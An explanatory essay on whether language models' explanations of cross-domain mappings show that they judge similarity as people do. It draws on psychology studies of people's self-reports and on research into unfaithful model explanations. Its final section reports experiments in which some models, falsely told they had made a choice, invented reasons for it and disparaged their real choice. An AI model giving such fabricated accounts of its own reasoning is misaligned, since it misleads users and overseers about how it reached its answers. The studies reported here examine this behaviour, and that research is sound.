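# Using language models' explanations to test whether they judge similarity as people do

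## What the test claims and what it assumes

A cross-domain mapping matches an item in one domain to an item in another, such as a doctor to a color. Psychologists study how people represent concepts by asking them for such mappings. In *Cross-domain semantic alignment*, Liu and Lupyan (2023) asked people to complete the sentence "If thunder were a musical instrument, it would be a…", and 53% answered "drum".

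Liu and Lupyan attribute the answer to sound, since real thunder can sound like a drum. But someone with no memory of either noise could also answer "drum" just from knowing the English phrase "thundering drums". Or the link could be a general quality such as loudness, which thunder and drums share with motorcycles. The answer alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The explanations differ in the kind of similarity involved, meaning the type of relation that links two items in a judgment.

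To find out which kinds of similarity people use, Liu and Lupyan asked them for their reasons and sorted the reasons into categories. Yehudai, Karidi and colleagues (2024), in *A Nurse is Blue and Elephant is Rugby*, applied the method to language models, programs that learn to predict text and can answer questions in writing. They found that the models' category shares (the percentage of explanations that fall into each category) were much like people's, and took this as a sign that the models rely on similar kinds of similarity. The models are now several generations old, but the same argument can still be made about newer ones. It matters because explanations are easy to collect, requiring only one more prompt and no access to the model's internals. They are also easy to read, which makes it tempting to use them as evidence about the reasoning behind an answer.

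### The kinds of similarity

Liu and Lupyan's two raters worked with seven categories, the last of which covers people who had no reason to offer.

| Category | What links the two items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual similarity | They look, sound or feel alike | Rain as an instrument: a drum, because it sounds like one |
| Word association | The words occur together in language | Beijing as a color: red, through "red China" |
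| Thematic association | They occur in the same situations, whatever the language | A dog as a sport: frisbee, because dogs love to fetch |
| Common mediator | Both connect to some third thing | A sunny day as a fruit: an apple, through summer |
| Abstract alignment | They share a position on a general quality, such as good or bad, strong or weak | A cloudy day as a fruit: a banana, because cloudy days are sad and mushy, like a rotting banana |
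| Phonological association | The words sound alike | A bear as a beverage: beer |
| Guessing | Nothing that the person can name | Mathematics as a color: black, "I was guessing" |

Perceptual similarity and phonological association can both involve sound, but phonological association concerns the sounds of words rather than of the things they name. Thunder and drums make similar noises, whereas bears and beer only have similar-sounding names.

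The lines between some of the other categories are less clear. Liu and Lupyan told their raters to choose thematic association when two things share a context that need not involve language, and word association when the link comes from language. Dogs chase frisbees whether or not anyone writes about it, so the frisbee answer counts as thematic. That rule is reasonable for people, who have seen dogs in parks, but harder to apply to a language model that learned about dogs and frisbees from text.

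Loudness is also hard to classify as perceptual or abstract. In a later experiment, Liu and Lupyan had people rate words on 21 general scales, including silent/loud alongside bad/good and weak/strong. "Both are loud" could therefore describe a perceptual match or an abstract one. People also differ in whether they read such scales literally or metaphorically. When they rated musical instruments from soft to hard, some thought of the material and others of the sound, so some rated flutes as soft and others as hard. Even the standard example of abstract alignment is partly perceptual, because a rotting banana is mushy.

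### Similarity and association

Researchers on word meaning have long used a coarser distinction, between similarity and association. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) illustrates it with cars. A car is similar to a bike because both have wheels and are means of transport. A car is associated with petrol because the two constantly occur together, but it is nothing like petrol. Coffee and cups are also associated but not similar, yet WordSim-353, an older and widely used set of ratings, rates coffee and cup as closer than car and train. Its instructions blurred the two relations, and raters mostly scored association.

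Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to separate similarity from association. They recruited 500 native English speakers to rate 999 word pairs on a scale from 0 to 6. The instructions illustrated similarity with synonyms (cup and mug) and near-synonyms (alligator and crocodile), then warned that car and tyre, or car and crash, are related but not similar. Raters handled this distinction well, giving low scores to pairs such as movie and theater despite their strong association.

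Similarity and association still overlap a good deal. Hill and colleagues took about 72,000 word pairs that people had produced by free association and compared the strength of association with the words' closeness in WordNet, a database that arranges words by type. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Car and bike, for example, are both similar and associated, so a rater who has to pick one label for the pair must leave out one of the relations.

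SimLex-999 measures what is also called taxonomic similarity, which holds between two things of the same type. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) counts car and bicycle as similar in this sense because both are vehicles. According to *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026), taxonomically similar words can replace one another in many sentences, while thematically related words, such as coffee and mug, play complementary parts in the same scene.

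People and models do not always favor the same relation. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which people decide which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. Given "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat". The researchers inferred the models' choices from their internal representations, the lists of numbers into which a model converts words, by checking which word's numbers were closer to those for "cat". All 17 models without instruction training picked "rat". For "dryer", people chose "lint" and the models chose "dishwasher". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge by association where models judge by type, but they caution that a handful of examples, which they selected for disagreement, cannot support a strong conclusion. The models did well overall, with scores close to the 82% at which an average person agrees with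 the majority. It seems, then, that a model can match people's answers at a high rate and still use a different kind of similarity on particular items.

Models that learn from text do not necessarily capture association better than similarity. Hill and colleagues found in 2014 that every model they tested did. More recently, in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted representations from LLaMA3-70B, a large open model. The similarities between these representations correlate with the SimLex-999 ratings at about 0.78, against 0.46 for FastText, an older method that assigns each word one fixed list of numbers. This result concerns the model's representations, and the researchers did not ask it for reasons.

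The seven categories don't include taxonomic similarity, and cross-domain questions rule it out, since no musical instrument is a kind of weather. If models judge similarity more by type and people judge it more by association, questions about thunder and drums will not reveal the difference.

### From an answer to a conclusion

The argument that models rely on the same kinds of similarity as people has four links:

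1. The model gives an answer: "drum".
2. The model gives a reason: "because thunder sounds like a drum".
3. A person or a program puts the reason in a category: perceptual similarity.
4. The researcher adds up the category shares over all the questions and compares them with people's.

If the shares match, the researcher concludes that the model and the people rely on the same kinds of similarity. Each step in this inference depends on an assumption.

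The test assumes that some relation between thunder and drums produced the model's answer. That isn't always true. Liu and Lupyan found that people answer "dog" to all sorts of animal questions, apparently because a dog is the first animal that comes to mind. A model could likewise have a default instrument. Its answer could also depend on phrasing. Yehudai and colleagues acknowledge that changing the question template, or how the model's output is selected, can change the response.

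The test assumes that the reason reports what produced the answer. Liu and Lupyan write that even people's explicit explanations do not always reflect the processes they use, and they ran further experiments without explanations. This is a greater concern for models, because the reason is simply more generated text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may alter the decision it is meant to explain. Yehudai and colleagues gave the models people's answers to explain, so a model that would have said "cymbal" still had to write a reason for "drum". That reason cannot be a report of how the model reached its own answer.

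Sorting reasons into categories assumes that the wording of each reason determines its category. "Because both are loud" does not determine one, and neither does "because drums thunder", which could refer to the noise or to the phrase. If sorters must pick a category anyway, their choice is counted in the category shares as if it were a fact about the model.

Comparing totals relies on a different assumption, that if people and a model give each kind of reason equally often, they give the same kinds on the same questions. Suppose there are only two questions, which instrument thunder would be and which color Beijing would be. People explain "drum" by the sound and "red" by the phrase "red China", while a model explains "drum" by the phrase "thundering drums" and "red" by the look of the city's walls. Both sets of reasons are half perceptual similarity and half word association, so the shares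 match even though the stated kind of reason differs on both questions.

Even if the model and people give each kind of reason in matching shares, it takes a further step to conclude that they judge similarity in the same way. Researchers who use models to study human thought call such a step a linking hypothesis, a rule that maps some measure of the model onto human performance. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) gives a clear example: the more similar a model's representations of two numbers are, the longer people should take to say which number is larger. Timing people's answers could refute that prediction. The category comparison assumes that the share of written reasons of a given kind measures reliance on that kind. This rule is much harder to check because nobody has observed the model's reliance.

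In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) survey how researchers evaluate explanations and find that many tests rest on an assumption close to this rule, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state the assumption but leave its validity open to debate. The thunder example gives some reason to doubt it, since sound, phrase and loudness are different reasons for choosing the same answer, the drum. Yehudai and colleagues also caution that the connection between a model's explanations and the factors behind its mappings is unclear and needs further work.

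### Plausibility and faithfulness

The test depends most on the link between the reason a model gives and its answer. A self-explanation is text in which a model gives reasons for an answer attributed to it. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer.

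Suppose a model answers "drum" for thunder, rain, snow and fog because "drum" is its default for anything to do with weather. If it writes that it chose "drum" for thunder because thunder rumbles like a drum, readers will find the explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful because that isn't why the model gave the answer. If the model instead writes that it says "drum" for all weather, the explanation is faithful, but most readers would think it a poor reason because it gives no information about thunder.

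There is reason to expect language models in particular to give explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, point out that models learn from a wide range of human writing, and that developers then adjust them using people's judgments of their responses. Both stages favor text that reads like good human reasoning, without guaranteeing that a stated reason matches the computation behind the answer.

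Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that no one can rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Human judgment of an explanation measures plausibility, so that is what Yehudai and colleagues measured when they sorted a sample of explanations into sensible and not sensible. The category shares seem to measure plausibility too. Matching shares show that a model writes the sorts of reasons that people write. We would expect roughly that from a system that learned from people's writing, whether or not the reasons affected its answers.

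Self-explanations still have some value. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behavior better after reading its explanations, and for the best models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The drum answer can be tested with a similar prediction. If the model chose a drum because of the sound, it should choose another instrument for a silent flash of lightning, but if "drum" is its default for weather, it should choose a drum again.

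## Setting the human baseline: what people say and what predicts their answers

To compare a model's reasons with people's, researchers first need to know how often people give each kind of reason. Liu and Lupyan counted people's reasons in the first of three experiments. In the other two, they asked for no explanations and tried to predict people's answers and judgments from separate measures of similarity. The results agree on some points but not others, which affects how much researchers can rely on the explanations as a benchmark.

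### The reasons people give

To collect items to ask about, Liu and Lupyan recruited 50 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them list five examples from each of 12 domains, including animals, jobs, cities, colors, weather and supernatural things. They used the most frequent examples in their questions. The lists also showed how readily each item comes to mind. For example, "dog" made up 38 of the 250 animals listed, or 15.2%.

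Twelve domains give 132 possible pairings of a starting domain with a target domain. Liu and Lupyan used 32, partly because the full set would have needed too many participants and partly because some pairings are dull. For example, if you ask what color an animal would be, people just name the animal's color. The researchers turned the 32 pairings into 75 statements to complete, such as "If a doctor were an animal, they would be a…". Another 80 people completed about 19 statements each, so every statement had answers from 20 people.

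Participants gave all their answers before explaining any of them. They then saw each answer again, next to its question, and wrote why they had given it. The instructions told them to be precise and to avoid replies such as "it's obvious", but anyone with no idea could write "I was guessing". Two raters sorted the reasons into the seven categories, sometimes putting one reason in several.

Abstract alignment was the most common kind of reason, both overall and in 26 of the 32 domain pairings. The raters found it in 718 of 1,520 responses (47%).

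Liu and Lupyan also calculated a convergence rate for each answer, the proportion of people who gave the same answer to the same question. If 5 of 20 people say that a dog would be a doctor, that answer has a convergence rate of 25%. The average rate varied with the kind of reason people gave:

| Reason given | Average convergence rate |
|---|---|
| Word association | 21% |
| Perceptual similarity | 18% |
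| Common mediator | 15% |
| Thematic association | 12% |
| Guessing | 12% |
| Abstract alignment | 11% |

With 20 people per question, an answer that only one person gives has a rate of 5%, so a rate of 11% means that about two people gave the same answer. People who offered an abstract reason agreed with one another slightly less than people who said they were guessing.

The low agreement on questions where people gave the most common reason can be explained by some kinds of similarity leaving fewer options than others. When asked which city a demon would be, 6 of 20 people said Las Vegas, and 4 of the 6 mentioned its nickname, "Sin City". Few other cities have a nickname that fits. Half of the participants said that a sunny day would be orange, mostly because the sun is that color. A general quality narrows the choice much less. Liu and Lupyan point out that several instruments could be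 equally close to a cat on different dimensions, so one person might pick a harp because both are elegant and another a flute because both are light. They also suggest that people may fall back on abstract qualities when there is no obvious phrase or resemblance, which would make those questions harder to agree on.

The 12% for guessing also makes sense. The category included people who wrote that their answer was the first thing that came to mind, and the same few things tend to come to mind first for many people.

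### Predicting answers and ratings without explanations

In Experiment 2, Liu and Lupyan asked 165 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison the same kind of question, but didn't ask why, to avoid relying on stated reasons. Each student answered 80 questions from a set of 320. The instructions discouraged repeating an answer, such as "guitar," across questions. After dropping four students who failed attention checks, the researchers tested whether five properties of an answer predicted how many people gave it.

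**Baseline frequency** is how often people listed an item when asked only for examples of its domain. It corrects for answers that are popular whatever the question. When asked which job a flute would be, 20% of people said "teacher", but "teacher" made up only 7% of the jobs people listed when asked for examples, so the flute must have contributed to the difference.

**The association random walk** measures how easily one word leads to another. It uses the Small World of Words, a large study in which participants saw a word and wrote up to three others that it brought to mind. Nobody wrote "thief" in reply to "rat", but people's replies link the two words through "snitch" and "steal". The walk starts at one word and repeatedly moves to an associated word at random, with longer routes counting for less. The more likely it is to reach the second word, the closer the two words are. The score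 is 0.23 for tiger and hunter, although nobody replied "hunter" to "tiger", and 0.004 for violin and lawyer.

**Word embeddings** here are lists of numbers that the program FastText computes from the contexts in which words occur. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Liu and Lupyan used a version trained on Wikipedia.

**Sensorimotor similarity** comes from the Lancaster norms, a database of ratings of how people experience the things that words refer to. Each word has a profile of 11 ratings. Six cover the senses, including the sense of one's own body from inside, and five cover the parts of the body that people use to act, such as the hands or mouth.

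**Abstract dimensions** come from the semantic differential, in which people place a word on scales between two opposite adjectives. Liu and Lupyan had 170 people rate words on 21 seven-point scales. Fifteen cover evaluation (such as bad/good), potency (weak/strong) and activity (slow/fast), which earlier research had found to be the main dimensions of such ratings. The other six include masculine/feminine and religious/secular. Averaging the ratings gives each word a profile of 21 numbers.

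For the last three measures, the researchers compared two words by the cosine of their lists. For lists *a* and *b*, the formula is

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²)

To calculate the cosine, we multiply the matching entries of two profiles, add up the results, and divide by the product of the profiles' magnitudes. The cosine is 1 when the profiles have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. Dividing by the magnitudes makes the comparison depend on the pattern of the numbers rather than their overall size.

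Students gave so many different answers that rating them all on the 21 scales would have taken more than 2,000 raters. Liu and Lupyan therefore restricted the ratings and their main analysis to animals, jobs and musical instruments. They chose these to avoid mappings with obvious answers, such as mapping a cow to milk or a ghost to white.

Experiment 2 covered only answers that students had produced, and some of those were stored facts rather than comparisons. For Experiment 3, the researchers wrote 417 statements, again about animals, jobs and instruments. They chose the endings to range from close to distant on the abstract dimensions. For a dove as an instrument, wind chimes were closest and an organ was farthest. 132 people then rated how good each comparison was, from 1 (terrible) to 7 (excellent). The researchers told them that the task was odd, but that it is easier to imagine a cat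 as a manager than an apple as a giraffe.

The researchers analyzed both experiments with regression, which estimates how much each measure contributes while holding the others constant. Each coefficient below is roughly the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when a measure rises by one standard deviation.

| Measure | How many people gave the answer (Experiment 2) | How good people thought the comparison was (Experiment 3) |
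|---|---|---|
| Baseline frequency | 0.40 | Not used |
| Association random walk | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Abstract dimensions | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Word embeddings | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.09 |
| Sensorimotor similarity | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.05 |

Baseline frequency was the strongest predictor of people's answers. An average of 8% of students said "dog" across the things they were asked about. Experiment 3 didn't need this measure because everyone rated endings that the researchers supplied.

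In Experiment 2, word embeddings and the random walk seem to explain some of the same answers. The two measures have a correlation of 0.43, and when Liu and Lupyan left the random walk out of the analysis, the coefficient for embeddings rose to 0.17 and became significant. The weak result for embeddings therefore probably doesn't mean that language is unimportant.

Abstract dimensions had a small effect on answers and the largest effect on ratings. The effect held in both experiments after Liu and Lupyan controlled for the other measures, which is good reason to think that these dimensions matter. It is less clear that they matter most, because the researchers picked the endings in Experiment 3 to cover a wide range of abstract distance and did not spread out the other measures in the same way. A measure that varies more has more opportunity to affect the ratings.

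Many dimensions contribute, including some that people consider irrelevant. Another 40 people rated how much sense it makes to arrange animals, jobs or instruments along each scale. They thought cruel/kind made little sense for instruments or jobs, yet it was among the best predictors of which jobs people thought suited which instruments. Removing the scales rated less meaningful worsened the predictions about as much as removing the more meaningful ones. People's ratings of instruments from stupid to smart were also somewhat systematic. Liu and Lupyan suggest this may be because of stereotypes about who plays them or the prestige of classical music.

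Some of this information is available in text. Liu and Lupyan used word embeddings to estimate where each word falls on the 21 scales and compared the estimates with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.52 for masculine/feminine and 0.50 for silent/loud, but only 0.07 for soft/hard and negative for religious/secular. In principle, a learner could therefore pick up part of what people know about these qualities from text alone, though the researchers don't claim that people learn it this way.

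### Where the reasons and the measures disagree

Abstract alignment was the most common reason people gave in Experiment 1, and it predicted answers and ratings in experiments where nobody had to give a reason. The scale ratings also came from separate groups of people. This makes it unlikely that people just make up abstract reasons when asked to explain.

This agreement is between groups, however, so it does not confirm any one person's explanation. Someone might say that a priest would be a harp because both are peaceful. That could be true, but Experiment 3 suggests that people judge a match by many qualities at once, including some they would call meaningless if asked. An explanation that mentions only one quality probably leaves out a lot.

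People's stated reasons and the predictors of their answers disagree most clearly on perceptual similarity. In Experiment 1, people who gave perceptual reasons converged more than any group except those who cited word associations. In Experiment 2, sensorimotor similarity did not predict convergence. Liu and Lupyan found this surprising and attributed it to the measure, since perceptual matches depend on details that the norms probably miss. For example, the 11 Lancaster ratings for thunder show that people experience it mainly by hearing, as they do drums and trumpets, but not that it rumbles.

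The choice of domains may also have contributed. Experiment 1 included weather and colors, which produced answers like the orange sunny day, but the main analysis of Experiment 2 left them out and included jobs, which have no particular look or sound. In Experiment 3, which used the same three domains, sensorimotor similarity had a significant but weak effect. The result therefore gives little reason to doubt people who say they chose a drum because of its sound.

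The random walk is difficult to match with any single category because it would count links through a common phrase, through a shared situation (cow and farmer), or through a third thing (a sunny day leads to summer, and summer to apples). Experiment 1 treats these as three different reasons. The walk therefore shows that associations affect people's answers, but not which kind.

Baseline frequency had the largest coefficient in Experiment 2, but the only similar category of reason is guessing. People who answer "dog" by default may not realize they are doing so. If they write that a nurse would be a dog because both are loyal, the raters would count the reason as abstract alignment. The results of Experiment 1 can't show how often this happened.

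### How well people can report their own reasoning

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people know why they do things. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, claimed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. One of their experiments closely resembles the cross-domain task. They had 81 students memorize pairs of words, including "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. As the researchers expected, memorizing "ocean-moon" made students more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, memorizing the pair doubled the rate of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%.

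The students then explained their answers. Nearly all could still recall nearly all of the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs had influenced them, about a third said yes, but these reports were also unreliable. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had probably affected.

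Some of the explanations in the experiment may have been right. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer anyway, then about half of those who gave it would have done so without the word pair, and a mother's choice of detergent could be the real reason for some of them. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. They also say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

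Their explanation is that people judge what would plausibly cause such a response, instead of looking back at what did. Liking the box is a more plausible reason for thinking of Tide than having memorized "ocean-moon". If this is right, someone who never took part should be able to produce the same reasons. In a test Nisbett and Wilson describe, women read a job applicant's file and judged her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then said how much each detail had affected their judgments, while observers who had not read the file guessed the effects from short descriptions.

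The two groups gave very similar reports. Both were accurate about judgments of the applicant's intelligence, with correlations between reported and actual effects of 0.94 for participants and 0.98 for observers. For the other three judgments, the participants' reports were almost unrelated to the actual effects, and the observers did no better. Critics have disputed the statistics, and one reanalysis found evidence that the participants had some access to their own reasoning.

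Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Liu and Lupyan did not ask anyone to explain other people's mappings, so their data can't show whether participants' explanations meet that standard. A model that explains answers people gave, as the models did in Yehudai and colleagues' study, is in the observer's position. Its reasons could resemble people's simply because both draw on the same common ideas about which things go together.

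Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people can reliably report what they paid attention to, provided that they do so at the time or very soon afterwards, while the information is still in short-term memory. On their account, people cannot report steps that never had their attention. When asked about such steps, they have to work out an answer, which may have little to do with what happened.

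Ericsson and Simon argue that many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed invited this kind of guesswork. Some researchers asked questions that people could answer without remembering anything, such as why they had taken more electric shocks than average. Some asked why participants had behaved differently from another group, a comparison no participant could have made at the time. Researchers also often asked after too much time had passed. When they asked better questions, people did much better. In one card-sorting experiment, participants' reasons fitted where they had put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

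Liu and Lupyan's first experiment partly meets this standard. They asked about particular answers, displayed each answer as a reminder, and let people say that they had been guessing. But participants gave explanations only after answering about 19 questions, and the researchers asked for their reasons rather than what had gone through their minds. They also discouraged replies such as "because it seemed correct", which may sometimes have been the honest answer. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who could tell winning patterns from losing ones but said that he didn't know how they differed. When the experimenters pressed him for a description, he gave an incorrect one.

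On this view, some reasons are probably more trustworthy than others. A person who gets from a sunny day to an apple by first thinking of summer may remember that thought. If "drum" comes to mind the moment they read "thunder", they have only the word to remember. Ericsson and Simon note that quick recall of familiar information often leaves no trace of how it happened. The person can still say that thunder sounds like a drum, and may well be right, but they worked out that reason afterwards.

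In studies of "choice blindness", people explained choices they had never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face. On some trials the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 trials he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

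Participants noticed the switch at once in only 13% of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26% when later mentions are included. In the other trials, they usually explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman gave dark hair as the reason. A few reasons reflected the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the photograph they were shown looked solemn.

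Raters who did not know which trials involved a switch scored the explanations for emotion, detail and confidence, and found no difference between explanations of real and switched choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards suggested participants had not simply been too polite to mention the trick. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) extended the effect beyond faces to shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea, who noticed no more than a third of the switches.

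Choice blindness shows that people can give a detailed and confident reason that they did not use to choose, and that readers can't necessarily tell. It does not show that the reasons Liu and Lupyan's participants gave were false, because they were explaining answers they really had given. Sorting reasons into categories would not identify the false ones, because a false reason can fit a category as well as a true one. The same applies when a language model explains an answer it is told it gave.

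It is safest, then, to treat people's explanations as a baseline for what people say when asked to justify a cross-domain mapping. About half of the time, they say that the two things share an abstract quality. Less often, they say that the things look or sound alike or have a common association. We can fairly ask whether a model's explanations follow the same pattern. Experiments 2 and 3 offer a better human comparison for testing whether a model arrives at its mappings as people do, because participants gave their answers and ratings without having to explain them.

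## Getting answers and explanations from a model

Yehudai and colleagues gave language models the 75 statements that Liu and Lupyan had put to people, and scored the models' answers against people's. They then asked models to explain answers that people had given, so the explanations are limited evidence of how the models themselves judge similarity.

### Collecting and scoring the answers

The researchers gave the answering task to three Flan models, which are trained on a wide range of language tasks, and three Llama-2-chat models, which are designed for conversation. They preferred open models because they couldn't know how a company's private model processes a prompt.

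The researchers worded each statement in four ways. One was a question, such as "If a doctor were a color, what would it be?" The others were unfinished sentences ending in "it would be", "it would be a" and "it would be an". They varied the article because "an" would favor answers like "organ" over "drum". They also told the Llama models to answer in one word.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The researchers used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. They had four answers per statement and kept the most common one, breaking ties at random. They left out a seventh model, Mistral-7B, because it didn't follow the instructions and gave answers that were too long or irrelevant.

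Their score, match at K or M@K, is the proportion of questions on which the model's answer is among the K most popular human answers:

M@K = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢⱼ, with j running from 1 to K

Here N is the number of questions, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if the model's answer to question i is the jth most popular human answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose people's answers for the doctor, from most to least popular, are white, red, blue and green. "White" counts for M@1, "red" counts for M@3 but not M@1, and "green" counts only for M@any, which accepts any answer that at least one person gave.

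| Score | Flan-xl | Flan-xxl | Flan-ul2 | Llama-7B | Llama-13B | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M@1 | 12.2% | 8.1% | 18.9% | 24.3% | 21.6% | 16.2% |
| M@3 | 23.0% | 14.9% | 28.4% | 36.5% | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| M@any | 39.2% | 32.4% | 55.4% | 54.1% | 56.8% | 50.0% |

For comparison, the researchers checked how often each person gave the most popular answer among the rest of the group. People did so about 17.4% of the time. Three of the models scored higher, and the researchers suggest that some models may be closer to typical human behavior than an individual person is.

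This comparison favors the models, because each person gave one answer, typical or not, while greedy decoding and a majority vote pick out a model's most likely answer. A model whose probabilities exactly matched the distribution of people's answers would score close to 100%, since its most likely answer would be people's most common answer on essentially every question. Llama-7B's most likely answer differed from people's most common answer on about three questions in four. Its lead over a single person is also small. The percentages work out as fractions of 74 questions, so Llama-7B matched on 18, while a typical person would match on about 13.

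Exact word matching also makes the scores less reliable. Most people said a drum would be thunder, but a model said "stormy" and got no credit for nearly the same idea. Yehudai and colleagues suggest that this may be why larger models did no better than smaller ones, since a model that says "latte" where people say "coffee" also scores nothing. They therefore regard their scores as a lower bound.

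M@any has the opposite weakness of rewarding default answers. A model that said "dog" to every animal question would often match somebody, since some people do the same. The researchers compare their scores with random guessing within the domain. A tougher baseline would answer every question with the item people name most often in that domain.

The models agreed with people more on questions where people agreed with one another. When the researchers gave those questions more weight, the scores rose by at least 30 percentage points. The size of the increase is hard to interpret because the researchers don't state how they normalized the weighted scores.

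Nobody seems to have repeated this task with current models in published work. Liu, Dubova and Conklin (2026) also study cross-domain mapping in people and language models in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, but they examine creativity rather than the reasons behind an answer.

### One answer or many

Sampling 20 answers from a chat model, choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, probably wouldn't be a good substitute for asking 20 people. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) compared a chat model with its base model, the version before developers train it to act as an assistant. They sampled 50 responses to each of eight open-ended prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The chat model's responses covered fewer topics than the base model's for all eight prompts.

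Twenty samples from a chat model are more like one person answering 20 times than like answers from 20 people. They are still useful for checking whether the model nearly always answers "drum" or its answers vary among several instruments.

### Explaining someone else's answer

For the explanations, Yehudai and colleagues used the three Llama models and added Mistral-7B, which they considered strong at explanation and reasoning. The prompt asked the model to answer in one word and then "provide a clear explanation for your answer". It then gave the question, a human answer that the researchers had filled in, and the word "Explanation", from which the model continued.

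They sampled these explanations at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how readily a model departs from its most probable next token, and at 0 the model always picks that token (greedy decoding). Four samples for each of the four wordings gave 16 explanations per statement, or 1,200 per model. They don't explain why their published counts add up to 1,289 for Llama-70B and 1,111 for Mistral-7B.

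They also don't say which of the 20 human answers they filled in. If it was the most popular one, Llama-7B would have given that answer itself on about a quarter of the questions, and Llama-70B on about a sixth. We can't estimate this for Mistral-7B because it has no scores from the answering task.

When asked what fruit a football would be, people typically said a pineapple, but a model said an orange. The explanation the researchers print is for the pineapple. It mentions an irregular shape and a hard outer layer with small bumps, and they cite it as evidence that models, like people, give perceptual reasons. These are good reasons for saying "pineapple", but they don't explain why a model said "orange".

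One advantage of supplying the answer is that people and models then explain the same pairs. If each explained their own answers, a model might give more perceptual reasons just because its answers happened to look more like the things in the questions. Supplying the answer also suits a researcher who wants to know which reasons a model will produce for a given pair. For example, one model explained why a truck would be a beer by saying that truck drivers may enjoy a beer on their breaks, which shows that the model can connect trucks with beer through their drivers.

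When a model explains a person's answer, we don't learn whether the model would choose beer, or why. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a model's report about itself counts as introspection only if the model's internal states and processes help cause the report's content. An explanation of a person's answer can't meet that condition, because the model didn't choose the answer.

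Yehudai and colleagues also checked whether the explanations made sense. For each of the 75 statements, they drew one explanation at random from Mistral-7B and one from Llama-13B. One of the authors judged 87% of the Mistral-7B explanations and 69% of the Llama-13B explanations to be sensible.

These figures measure only plausibility, and they rest on one person's judgment. Nobody rated the human explanations in the same way, so we don't know whether people would score higher or lower than 87%. Mistral-7B, the model the researchers had dropped for not answering properly, did best on this check, so a model can evidently justify answers well even if it is poor at giving them.

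### Whether models notice that an answer isn't theirs

If a model can detect that an answer wasn't its own, it might report this instead of inventing a reason. Several recent experiments test this by attributing to a model an answer it did not give.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the choice-blindness experiments, in which people defend choices they never made. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of chatbot responses, picked the better one in each pair and gave reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had picked the other response and asked what made that response stronger. Nine of the models went along with this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in between 4.1% and 33.0%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, first preferred a response that steered the discussion toward practical steps and called the other one repetitive. After being told it had chosen the repetitive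 response, it praised that response as focused and clear, and described its actual choice as a confusing tangent.

The models could spot the false choice by rereading their earlier reasons, so Wu also ran a version in which they first gave only a label. Four models then accepted the false choice significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted it. Models were also more likely to accept a false choice when their original preference was weak.

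These results are a reason for caution with cross-domain questions. A model that answers in one word has no written reasons to reread when it explains its answer, and it is unlikely to have a strong preference between a pear and a banana when asked what fruit a cloudy day would be. The models in Yehudai and colleagues' study had even less information, because the prompt contained no earlier answer of their own.

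Some models process their own text differently from text written by others. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models process responses to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some from the other models. Each model was most certain about the next token when the text was its own. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and grew with size. In another experiment, they wrote the opening of an answer for Llama-3.1-70B and asked it whether someone had done so. On the five topics where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave the correct report a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They conclude that a model behaves differently after a supplied opening than it does naturally. A model may therefore explain a supplied answer differently from one of its own.

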